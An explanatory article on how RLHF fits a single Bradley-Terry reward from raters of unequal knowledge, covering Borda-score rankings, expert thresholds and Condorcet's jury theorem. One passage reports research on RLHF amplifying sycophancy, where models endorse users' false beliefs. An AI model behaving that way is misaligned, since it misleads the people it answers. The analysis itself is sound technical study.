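# Pooling raters of unequal knowledge into a single Bradley-Terry reward

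## How do many raters' comparisons become one reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model that has only learned to predict text will reproduce what its training text contains, including mistakes. Developers want answers that are helpful and true but have no formula for either quality. People can, however, judge which of two answers is better. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score, the reward, and then adjusts the model to produce answers that score highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF as the dominant way of fitting language models to human goals after their initial training.

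The raters who make the comparisons (often called "annotators" or "labelers" in the literature) differ in what they know. Those who are usually right about a given factual question are experts on it, whatever their profession, and those who lack the knowledge are lay raters. The same person may be an expert on one prompt and a lay rater on the next. Standard training does not record which raters are experts on which prompts.

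### Collecting the comparisons

The correct answer to the prompt "What is the capital of Pennsylvania?" is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia was the capital, and most said yes. Only a third of a group of MIT students got it right, according to an interview with McCoy quoted by RetailWire. Prelec and colleagues suggest that most respondents remember only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state and conclude that it must be the capital. A misconception is a false belief like this one, so common among lay raters that they pick the true answer less than half the time.

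The split from that experiment is only an illustration here, because its participants weren't comparing a chatbot's answers. Suppose 70% of raters would choose "Philadelphia" over "Harrisburg" when they see the two side by side.

Developers start with a model already tuned on example answers and sample two answers from it for each prompt. In this example, one answer names Harrisburg and the other names Philadelphia, and both are equally fluent and equally long. A rater reads both and picks one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer are then added to the dataset as one row, which includes no information about who the rater was or what they knew about Pennsylvania.

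*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, one of its early models. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text. To save time, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking, and the reward data covered about 33,000 prompts. The researchers generally told contractors to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. That instruction helps when raters know a subject is beyond them, but it does little for a question like whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, where Prelec and colleagues found that people who answered wrongly were roughly as confident as those who answered correctly.

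### Fitting the reward

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It is easiest to picture as a series of games between players. Each player has a fixed ability and each game has a random outcome, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) puts it, so that the stronger player wins more often but not always. In RLHF the answers are the players and a rater's choice is the game. If r(a) is the reward of answer a, then

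P(a chosen over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give each answer an even chance. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The reward itself comes from a second network, typically a copy of the language model whose last layer now outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. This amounts to minimising the logistic loss, summed over all rows of the dataset:

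L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. A row adds little to the loss when the chosen answer already has a much higher reward, and a lot when the order is the wrong way round. Only differences matter. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and so Ouyang and colleagues were free to shift their rewards until the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

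With two answers one can solve for the result by hand. Let p be the pooled share, the fraction of all labels that favour Philadelphia once the raters' names are gone, and let d = r(Philadelphia) − r(Harrisburg). The average loss per label is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, which is zero when σ(d) = p, and hence

d = log(p/(1 − p)).

The fitted gap is the log odds of the pooled share. For p = 0.7 it is log(7/3), or about 0.85, in favour of Philadelphia. The average loss is 0.61 at that gap, 0.69 if both answers get the same reward, and 0.95 if Harrisburg is ahead by the same margin, so a reward that ranks the true answer first fits these data worse.

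Collecting more labels from the same population does not change the gap, only how precisely it is estimated. Choosing one answer 70 times out of 100 gives the same gap as choosing it 70,000 times out of 100,000. If every label favoured one answer, the gap would grow without limit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) avoids this in its analysis by adding a small penalty on large scores. It also proves that with more than two answers, the fit ranks them by a kind of average known as the Borda score.

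The two-answer formula assumes unlimited labels and a separate, freely adjustable reward for each answer. Real datasets have far fewer labels. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor because of cost. With one label per comparison, the Pennsylvania pair would enter the data as a single click, which has a 0.7 probability of going to Philadelphia if the rater is drawn at random from the pool. The network also learns from clicks on thousands of other prompts, so the reward it gives "Philadelphia" will depend partly on how raters judged other questions about capitals. For a pair like this one, the reward gap therefore tends toward the log odds, but in any particular reward model it may be above or below them.

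### Training on the reward

In the last stage the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Left unchecked, this tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those that raters saw, and a model that drifts far from them can collect high scores for bad text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training maximises

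E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, regarded as a set of probabilities over answers (a policy), and π_ref is the model from which training started. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and the coefficient τ sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximises this expression has a simple form:

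π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For the Pennsylvania pair, the odds of Philadelphia against Harrisburg after training equal the starting odds times (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ). Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer, Harrisburg, a probability of 80% and Philadelphia 20%, and the fitted gap is the 0.85 found above.

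| KL penalty τ | Factor applied to the odds of "Philadelphia" | Probability of "Philadelphia" after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 69 | 95% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.9% |

At the weaker penalties, a model that was right four times in five ends up wrong almost every time, although three raters in ten chose the correct answer throughout. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that errors that look minor in the reward can become large in the policy when the penalty is weak. The table shows the exact optimum. Practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimization, which moves the policy in small restricted steps, only approximate it.

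Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, starts from the policy formula and solves it for the reward. Apart from a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt, r(x, y) equals τ · log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the common term and leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the recorded choices:

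−log σ(τ log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − τ log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

Minimising it on the two-answer example gives the same odds as in the table, since the comparison model is the same and so is p. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly treats DPO as inheriting the problem of combining different people's judgements. (The symbols vary between papers: Rafailov and colleagues write β for τ, and Halpern and colleagues write β for 1/τ.)

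Rafailov and colleagues make a point that applies directly to the Pennsylvania prompt: a language model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. They use preference training to select the better behaviour. By the formula above, this works only if the raters are better informed than the people who wrote the text. When half of the raters hold the misconception, p is 0.5, the factor is 1, and training leaves the starting odds unchanged.

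### What pooling takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry formula has one reward for each answer and no term for the rater. This assumes, as Liu and colleagues point out, that all raters share the same underlying preference mechanism, so it makes no difference who supplies a label. Halpern and colleagues describe the raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of a common truth. Under this assumption, the three in ten raters who chose Harrisburg differ from the other seven only because of noise.

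Very different groups of raters can produce the same pooled data. In one group, every rater is unsure and picks Philadelphia with a probability of 70%. In another, 70 raters out of a hundred always pick Philadelphia and 30 always pick Harrisburg, because they know. If each rater judged the pair ten times under their own name, the two groups would be easy to tell apart. With the names gone, both give p = 0.7 and a gap of 0.85. (Some models give each rater a reliability parameter instead of assuming that all are alike, but they need to know which labels came from the same person.)

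Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In their opening example, the hidden context is income, and a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students to say less about a grant for poorer ones. They also list mixed objectives, noisy decisions and facts available to the rater but not to the model. They don't list false beliefs about the world separately. But what a rater knows about Pennsylvania affects the choice and is missing from the data, so it meets their definition, and it is reasonable to infer that their analysis applies to unequal knowledge.

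Raters with different tastes can disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose two answers both name Harrisburg, but one is a single word and the other includes a paragraph on the city's history. If 70% of raters prefer the short one, that figure reflects the audience's taste. Coyne observes that when raters stand in for a population, designers have no reason to expect them to agree and may want to measure the spread of opinion itself.

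Raters also make random errors, such as misreading an answer or clicking on the wrong side. These errors are independent of what other raters do and don't favour any particular wrong answer, so using many raters is a good remedy. *Agents seeking long-term access to the wisdom of the crowd* summarises the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that if people choose independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance of a correct majority quickly approaches certainty as the group grows. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of 15 is right about 95% of the time. In the fitted reward, random errors move p toward one half and so shrink the gap between the two answers' rewards, but the true answer keeps the higher reward as long as raters are right more often than not.

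That remedy fails when most raters share a misconception. Lay raters who reason from the size and fame of Philadelphia all make the same mistake, so each new one adds another vote for it. If each of 15 raters has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority is right about 5% of the time, and a larger panel does worse. When raters serve as evidence about a fact, Coyne advises choosing them for what they know, instead of using the representative sample that suits questions of taste.

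All of these can affect a single choice. A rater may pick the Philadelphia answer because of a false belief, by a slip, or because it sounds warmer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Agreement rates do not separate these causes. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had been equally contested, that rate would correspond to splits of about 84 to 16. The minority could be raters with different tastes, raters who slipped, or the only raters who knew the answer.

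## What does the fitted reward compute when raters disagree?

With only two answers, the fitted reward gap is the log odds of the pooled share. Most prompts have many possible answers, so one score per answer has to represent a table of pooled shares, one for each pair. If every rater had the same underlying reward and differed from the others only by Bradley-Terry noise, a single set of scores would reproduce the table exactly. When raters disagree for other reasons, usually no set of scores does, and the fit can only approximate the table. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out which approximation it gives.

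### A model of what the data leave out

Write u(a, z) for the value that a rater places on answer a. The variable z stands for the hidden context. Each comparison comes with its own z, drawn from a fixed distribution. Given z, the rater picks the answer with the higher value and tosses a coin if the two are equal. Averaging over z gives the pooled share of a over b:

p(a, b) = P[u(a, z) > u(b, z)] + ½ · P[u(a, z) = u(b, z)].

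The reward model learns only from these shares. All the randomness is in z, so the same notation covers a rater whose choice between the same two answers varies. For instance, adding an independent normal error to the value of each answer gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, an older model related to Bradley-Terry.

Siththaranjan and colleagues list cases where z is a rater's tastes or the objective a rater was told to apply, but z can also be what a rater knows. This reading is an inference, though it needs no extra mathematics. Let z be 1 for raters who know the capital of Pennsylvania and 0 for those who don't. Raters with z = 1 value "Harrisburg" above "Philadelphia", and raters with z = 0 do the reverse. If 30% know, the pooled share preferring "Philadelphia" is 0.7, as before.

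The meaning of u(a, z) depends on whether raters differ in taste or in knowledge. For a rater with unusual tastes, it is plausibly what the answer is worth to that person. For a rater who holds a misconception, it is what the answer seems to be worth when they label it, and they might revise that judgment after checking a reference such as a map.

### The Borda theorem and its proof

Suppose a developer draws the two answers in each comparison independently from the same comparison distribution D. The Borda score of an answer is the average probability that a rater prefers it to an answer drawn from D:

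B(a) = E[p(a, c)], with c drawn from D.

An answer compared with itself counts as a tie, so p(a, a) = ½. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who in the eighteenth century proposed a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below that candidate. Averaging those points over voters gives the score above, apart from a change of scale.

The theorem is that the fitted reward ranks the answers by their Borda scores. If finite rewards r* minimise the expected Bradley-Terry loss, then r*(a) > r*(b) exactly when B(a) > B(b).

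Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. For a single prompt, the expected loss is

L(r) = −E[p(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b))], with a and b drawn from D.

Take the derivative with respect to the reward of one answer, a. That reward appears in the comparisons a wins and in those it loses. Because p(a, c) + p(c, a) = 1, the two sets of terms combine into

∂L/∂r(a) = D(a) · E[σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)].

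At the minimum this derivative is zero for every answer. Dividing by D(a), which is positive for any answer that can come up in a comparison, leaves

B(a) = E[σ(r*(a) − r*(c))].

The left side is how often answer a wins on average, and the right side is how often the fitted model predicts it will win. So the fit gets each answer's overall win rate right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

Now define f(t) = E[σ(t − r*(c))]. This function is the same for all answers, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. The condition at the minimum becomes B(a) = f(r*(a)), so an answer with a higher reward has a higher Borda score, and vice versa. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version in which all pairs are equally likely and large scores are penalized. The penalty adds a term proportional to t to f, which remains strictly increasing, so the order doesn't change.

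### From chess tournaments to language models

The result is much older than language models. Organisers of round-robin chess tournaments, where every pair of players meets equally often, have long ranked players by their number of wins. *Note—Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments* describes a general class of models of competition that all produce this ranking. Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments that ended before everyone had met, where counting wins is unfair. In the late 1920s he proposed what is now called the Bradley-Terry model, and his paper includes the condition that predicted wins must match actual wins.

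According to Halpern and colleagues, Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered that condition in 1952, as did Ford in 1957, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that the pairwise probabilities come from a Bradley-Terry model, so that each player has a true strength to recover. The survey credits Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the form closest to its own theorem, which does not need that assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF and added the hidden context. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) connects the model to the Ratings Percentage Index and to a rating method that Wei and Kendall developed in the 1950s.

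### How much the theorem guarantees

Like the two-answer formula, the proof assumes unlimited labels and a freely adjustable reward for each answer. It also assumes the comparison distribution is known, and a different distribution can change the order of the answers.

When rewards are free, meaning each answer's reward can be set independently, an answer that every rater prefers to another always gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and others showing that this can fail when the reward must be a linear function of fixed features of the text. Changing a parameter to fit one comparison also changes the predictions for others, so the best overall fit may put a unanimous pair in the wrong order. Later work extended the result to richer classes of reward model. A network trained on real data may therefore depart from the Borda order even with enough labels.

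The theorem also assumes that finite rewards minimise the loss. Ford's condition for this, which Hunter recounts in his work on fitting the model, is that however the answers are split into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other. If one group wins every comparison, the reward gap between the groups grows without limit, as it does for two answers when every label agrees.

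Even in the ideal case, the fitted rewards are guaranteed to match only the order of the Borda scores, not the relative distances between them. With two equally common answers and a pooled share of 0.7, the Borda scores are 0.6 and 0.4 and the reward gap is 0.85. With a share of 0.9, the Borda scores are 0.7 and 0.3, so the gap between them doubles, but the reward gap grows 2.6 times, to 2.20. This matters because the reward gap and the KL penalty together determine how far training shifts the odds.

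Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley-Terry fit minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual shares and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. They also give the condition for a perfect match, which is that each answer a has a positive number h(a) such that the odds of a over b always equal h(a)/h(b). The odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must then equal the odds of a over c.

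Disagreeing raters can break this rule. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers in the order a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b. Every rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. No reward can match all three majorities. If all pairs are compared equally often, every Borda score is ½, so the fitted rewards are all equal, as they would be if every rater had guessed at random.

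Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem with a learned model. Each answer was a point a on a line from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, its value to every rater was a. From 0.8 upwards, its value was 2a for half of the raters and zero for the other half, so the mean was still a. The learned scores followed the Borda score closely and departed from the mean. By the formula above, a point at 0.9, which half of the raters value highly and half consider worthless, has a Borda score of 0.5. The point at 0.4, on which all raters agree, has the same Borda score, although its mean value is less than half as large.

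### Expected utility and within-rater percentiles

The fitted reward can differ from expected utility, the average of u(a, z) over the population. If raters gave numerical scores instead of choosing between answers, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover expected utility, since the mean of a set of scores minimises squared error. Expected utility takes account of how much each rater cares. In the Pell Grant example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, suppose 20% of students have low incomes and gain 10 units from hearing about the grant, while the other 80% lose 1 unit from reading an irrelevant paragraph. Including the information raises expected utility by 1.2 units. But only 20% of students would choose the answer that includes it, so the fitted reward is higher for the answer that leaves it out.

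Siththaranjan and colleagues prove an identity that makes the difference precise. Suppose all answers are equally likely to come up, and let F_z(a) be the percentile of answer a within the judgement of a rater with context z, meaning the fraction of answers which that rater values less than a, plus half the fraction valued equally. Then

B(a) = E[F_z(a)], with the average taken over z.

The proof changes the order of two averages. B(a) averages over opponents the share of raters who prefer a. We get the same result if we first find, for each rater, the share of opponents to which that rater prefers a, and then average over raters.

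Each rater's values become percentile ranks before the raters are averaged, and a percentile can't go above 1, however strongly the rater feels. An expert may value an answer they consider slightly inaccurate far above one they consider dangerous, but the two are only one place apart if no other answer ranks between them. When a rater's values are roughly normally distributed, the curve that turns values into percentiles is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Extreme judgements then count for less than they would in expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat this as always bad. It gives too little weight to students who badly need a grant, but a system that favours whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

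Ranks do carry some information about strength of preference. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, by Maskin, defends the Borda count on these grounds. Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because it rules out any sensitivity to intensity. He shows that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies a weaker condition together with several standard ones. If a voter ranks a above b with many options between them, the voter may strongly prefer a. This is only a rough sign, because it depends on which other options are available, and in RLHF those are whatever the language model happened to generate.

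### When the order matches expected utility

In one important case the compression does no harm. Split a rater's value into the population mean and a deviation, u(a, z) = ū(a) + ε(a). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the deviations are independent between answers and all have the same distribution, the fitted reward ranks answers by expected utility. (They also need a technical condition, which normal and uniform noise satisfy, that even a small difference in means shifts the odds.)

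If a has a higher mean than b and the noise is the same for both, the values raters give to a have the same distribution as those they give to b, shifted upwards. So a is at least as likely as b to beat any third answer, and it beats b more than half the time, which gives it a higher Borda score.

This covers random error, provided that it affects all answers alike. A misconception doesn't meet that condition. Raters who think Philadelphia is the capital overvalue that answer and undervalue Harrisburg, so the deviations for the two answers are correlated. The deviations are also distributed differently for different answers. Nearly every rater would reject "Paris", so its value hardly varies across raters, while the value of "Philadelphia" varies widely.

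### A case where the majority and the mean both lose

The reward can go wrong even when most raters prefer the answer with the higher expected utility, unlike in the grant example. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with an example that has three answers and three groups of raters. The percentiles follow from the identity above.

| Share of raters | Value of a, b, c | Percentile of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
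| 60% | 10, 3, 2 | 0.83, 0.50, 0.17 |
| 30% | 0, 3, 2 | 0.17, 0.83, 0.50 |
| 10% | 0, 1, 2 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 |
| Population mean | 6, 2.8, 2 | 0.57, 0.60, 0.33 |

Option a has the highest expected utility by a wide margin, and it also wins a majority against each alternative, since 60% of raters prefer a to b and 60% prefer a to c. But 90% prefer b to c, which gives b the highest Borda score, so the fitted reward ranks b first.

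The largest group values a at 7 units more than b but ranks them next to each other, so a leads by only a third of the percentile scale. The 30% group prefers b to a by just 3 units but ranks c between them, so b leads by two thirds of the scale. In the last group, b leads a by one third. Weighted by group size, a's lead is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20 and b's is 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.23, so b comes out ahead. This result depends on c being among the options, even though only the smallest group likes c best.

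With c set to zero, the fitted rewards are about 1.17 for b and 1.03 for a. The fitted model therefore predicts that b beats a in 54% of comparisons, a beats c in 74%, and b beats c in 76%. The true figures are 40%, 60% and 90%, respectively. These errors cancel out in each answer's average win rate. The odds rule fails badly here because the true odds of a over b times those of b over c are 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, while the true odds of a over c are 1.5.

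Halpern and colleagues describe a general tendency to favour broad acceptability over depth of support. No rater ranks answer b last, while 40% rank a last. Such a rule can be a sensible way to compromise between tastes. Critics of the Borda count object that it favours bland options over distinctive ones, and this objection is stronger when the contested answer is correct.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If everyone in the 60% group falsely claimed to prefer c to b, the Borda score of b would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and that of c would rise to 0.53. Their favourite, a, would then come first with an unchanged score of 0.57. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which voting theorists have long known about.

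### Why no other method can recover expected utility

A different loss function or a better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank answers by expected utility from anonymous comparisons, even with only two answers and unlimited comparisons.

Suppose raters compare two answers, a and b, and a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half of the raters value b at 3 and the other half at −1. In another, half value b at 1 and the other half at −3. The mean value of b is +1 in the first population and −1 in the second, so b should rank above a in the first and below it in the second. But half of the raters choose b in both populations, so the datasets have the same distribution, and a deterministic method must rank the answers the same way for both. Putting b first is wrong for the second population, while putting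 a first or tying them is wrong for the first.

These raters always choose the answer they value more, so their choices don't show how much more they value it. If raters sometimes chose the other answer, how often they did so would give some of this information. If the chance that a rater picks b over a were a straight-line function of the difference in value, the pooled share would show the difference in expected utility directly, because the average of a straight-line function is that function of the average. Halpern and colleagues explain that with any other curve, including the logistic one, two populations can have the same pooled share and different mean differences. On the logistic curve, for example, making a strong preference even stronger barely changes a probability that is already near 1.

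An approximate answer is still possible. The survey reports a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, who studied raters whose utilities u lie between 0 and 1 and who choose a over b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))). A larger η means that raters more reliably choose the answer they prefer. The result concerns the ratio of the best answer's expected utility to that of the answer with the highest Borda score. For large η, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². With a single comparison from each rater, no rule can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. So a developer may lose more expected utility when raters choose more reliably, because their choices then contain less information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

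For a question of fact, though, expected utility isn't necessarily the right target either. Suppose each rater values the answer they believe at 1 and the other at 0. If 70% believe the answer is Philadelphia, its expected utility is 0.7 and Harrisburg's is 0.3, so even a method that recovered expected utility perfectly would rank the wrong answer first. Harrisburg would rank first only if the experts valued it more, for instance at 3, which would raise its mean to 0.9. There is little reason to expect this, because Prelec and colleagues found that people were about equally confident whether their answer was right or wrong.

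## When does a shared misconception outweigh the experts?

Whether a rater knows the answer is hidden context. Its effect is easiest to see with two answers that are equally good except that one is true and the other is false. The Borda order of two answers is the majority's order, so the true answer ranks higher only if more than half of the labels favour it. With three or more answers, the order also depends on which ones raters compare. From here on, p is the share of labels that favour the true answer, so p = 0.3 in the Pennsylvania example.

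### The share of experts that the truth needs

Let a fraction e of the raters be experts, who choose the true answer with probability qE. The rest are lay raters, who choose it with probability qL. Averaging over the two groups gives

p = e·qE + (1 − e)·qL.

The true answer gets the higher reward when p is above one half. Setting p to 0.5 and solving for e gives the share of experts at which the two answers tie:

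e = (0.5 − qL)/(qE − qL).

If lay raters are right more than half the time, the threshold for the share of experts is negative, so the truth wins without any experts. If lay raters hold a misconception, the truth wins only when the share of experts in the pool exceeds that threshold.

Suppose experts are right 95% of the time and lay raters 30% of the time, a little below the one third of MIT students who knew the capital of Pennsylvania. Experts must then make up more than 0.20/0.65, or about 31%, of the pool for the true answer to score higher. If they make up only 10%, the share of all ratings that favor the true answer is 0.095 + 0.27 = 0.365. The reward gap is log(0.365/0.635) ≈ -0.55, so the true answer scores 0.55 lower than the false one.

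Every label has the same weight, so a rater's average contribution to the true answer is their accuracy minus 0.5. An expert who is right 95% of the time contributes 0.45, and a lay rater who is right 30% of the time contributes -0.20. One expert therefore cancels out 2.25 lay raters, and the true answer wins only if more than about 31% of raters are experts. Even if experts never made a mistake, this threshold would only fall to 29%. The lay raters' accuracy matters much more. The threshold is 10% if they are right 45% of the time, and 47% if they are right 10% of the time. If lay raters never pick the true answer, experts have to be a majority.

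The next table shows the results of training with the same raters. The starting model gives the true answer a probability of 75% (odds of 3 to 1), and the KL penalty τ is 0.1.

| Experts in the pool | Labels for the true answer (p) | Reward of the true answer minus that of the false one | Probability of the true answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | 0.06% |
| 10% | 36.5% | −0.55 | 1.2% |
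| 20% | 43% | −0.28 | 15% |
| 30% | 49.5% | −0.02 | 71% |
| 40% | 56% | +0.24 | 97% |
| 50% | 62.5% | +0.51 | 99.8% |

With 10% experts, training multiplies the odds of the truth by (0.365/0.635)^10, or about 0.004, so odds of 3 to 1 fall to about 0.012 to 1. The model goes from mostly wrong to mostly right over a narrow range of expert shares. A developer who doesn't know whether 20% or 40% of the raters understand a topic can't predict which answer the trained model will give. A stronger penalty makes the change more gradual. At τ = 1, the pool with 10% experts lowers the probability of the truth only from 75% to 63%.

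Real answers can be worded in many ways, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) has a result for that case. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. The paper divides the possible responses to a prompt into those that agree with the user's false belief and those that correct it. Each pairing of an agreeing response with a correcting one has log odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' preference shares exactly, agreeing responses get the higher reward on average if and only if the mean of these log odds is positive. With one response of each kind, this reduces to the two-answer formula. Because the mean is over log odds, a few pairings in which almost every rater prefers the correction can outweigh many in which a small majority prefers the agreeing response.

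Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer responses that agree with the user. A rater may like a supportive tone without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's misconception and pick the response that matches it. The second reason corresponds to the mixture above. They conjecture that the preference is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. This also seems plausible from the formula, because people who ask a question are less likely than others to know the answer, so e would be smaller among them than in a separate pool of raters.

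### Random error and shared error

Suppose instead that lay raters are right 55% of the time, so they know very little but lean slightly the right way. With 10% experts, p is 0.095 + 0.495 = 0.59 and the true answer leads by 0.36 in reward. At τ = 0.1, the trained model gives the true answer 99% of the time, compared with 1% when lay raters were right 30% of the time.

Random error can't reverse the pooled preference the way a misconception can. It only moves p towards one half, which weakens the preference whether it is right or wrong. If every rater, expert or lay, accidentally clicks on the wrong side one time in ten, the pooled share becomes 0.1 + 0.8p, which turns 0.59 into 0.572 and 0.365 into 0.392. The threshold stays at 31%.

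More labels reduce only the random error. In the pool with 10% experts, a single label favours the true answer 36.5% of the time, the majority of 11 labels from different raters about 18% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 0.3% of the time. The true answer is therefore more likely to win by luck in a small dataset. An analyst who checked the estimate would also see nothing wrong with it. The standard error of the reward gap falls from 0.21 after 100 labels to 0.02 after 10,000, so the false answer's lead looks increasingly secure.

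Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw the same distinction for a different kind of hidden context. They hypothesise that long exposure to distressing material or stressful working conditions changes what raters prefer. They too write the pooled share as an average, in their case over raters' possible states. If the effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act as noise and fade as labels accumulate. If some states are persistently more common and push judgements in one direction, the effect survives pooling, even when raters are independent. Correlation between raters is a separate problem, because it reduces the effective number of independent observations. The paper proposes an audit and has no measurements yet, but the algebra is the same whether the shift comes from stress or ignorance.

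### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) is the reason a large panel is a good remedy for random error. It concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is factually correct. The theorem assumes that voters are independent, meaning that whether one is right doesn't affect the probability that another is. It also assumes that they are competent, meaning that each is right with the same probability, which is above one half.

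Under these assumptions, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains this with the law of large numbers. As voters are added, the proportion of correct votes settles at the accuracy of the individual voter, which is above one half. In a group of only 13 voters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time, according to *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983). If voters are usually wrong, the chance of a correct majority falls towards zero as the group grows.

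Raters with unequal knowledge don't meet the competence assumption, but a generalised version of the theorem in the same review allows for them. In a large group, the chance of a correct majority depends only on the average competence. It approaches one if the average is above one half and zero if it is below. For a pool of experts and lay raters, this average is p in the mixture formula. The 31% threshold is therefore also the point at which a very large jury drawn from these raters would change its verdict.

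Small groups can deviate from this rule. If two voters are each right 72% of the time and a third is always wrong, their average competence is 48%, yet the majority is right 52% of the time because it is right whenever both good voters are. Equal votes can also waste knowledge when everyone is better than chance. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, five voters have accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. Their majority is right 87% of the time, less often than either of the two best voters alone. A suitably weighted vote is right more often than the equal-vote majority or either of the best voters.

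According to the review, a larger majority is stronger evidence that the group is correct when every voter is right more than half the time, but this can fail if even one voter is usually wrong. Suppose two voters are each right 80% of the time and a third is always wrong. When they split two to one, the majority is right two thirds of the time. When they are unanimous, they are always wrong, because the third voter agrees with the other two only when both are mistaken. Developers who treat high agreement between raters as a sign of good labels are therefore assuming that every rater is right more than half the time on every question in the dataset.

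### Why raters who work alone make the same mistake

Raters' errors can be correlated even when they label without seeing one another's choices, as they usually do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to assume otherwise, because votes that don't influence each other can still have common causes. Voters may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked under the same distracting conditions. The size and fame of Philadelphia are one such cause.

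A majority can be wrong even if only a small share of voters copy the same mistaken opinion. In an example that Grofman and colleagues report, each voter is right 60% of the time when deciding alone, but has a 20% chance of copying an opinion leader, who is also right 60% of the time. If the leader of a large group is wrong, the 20% who copy the leader are wrong, and so are 40% of the remaining 80%, for a total of 52%. The majority is therefore right only when the leader is, and its accuracy stays at 60% however many voters join. A popular but mistaken article could have the same effect on raters who had all read it.

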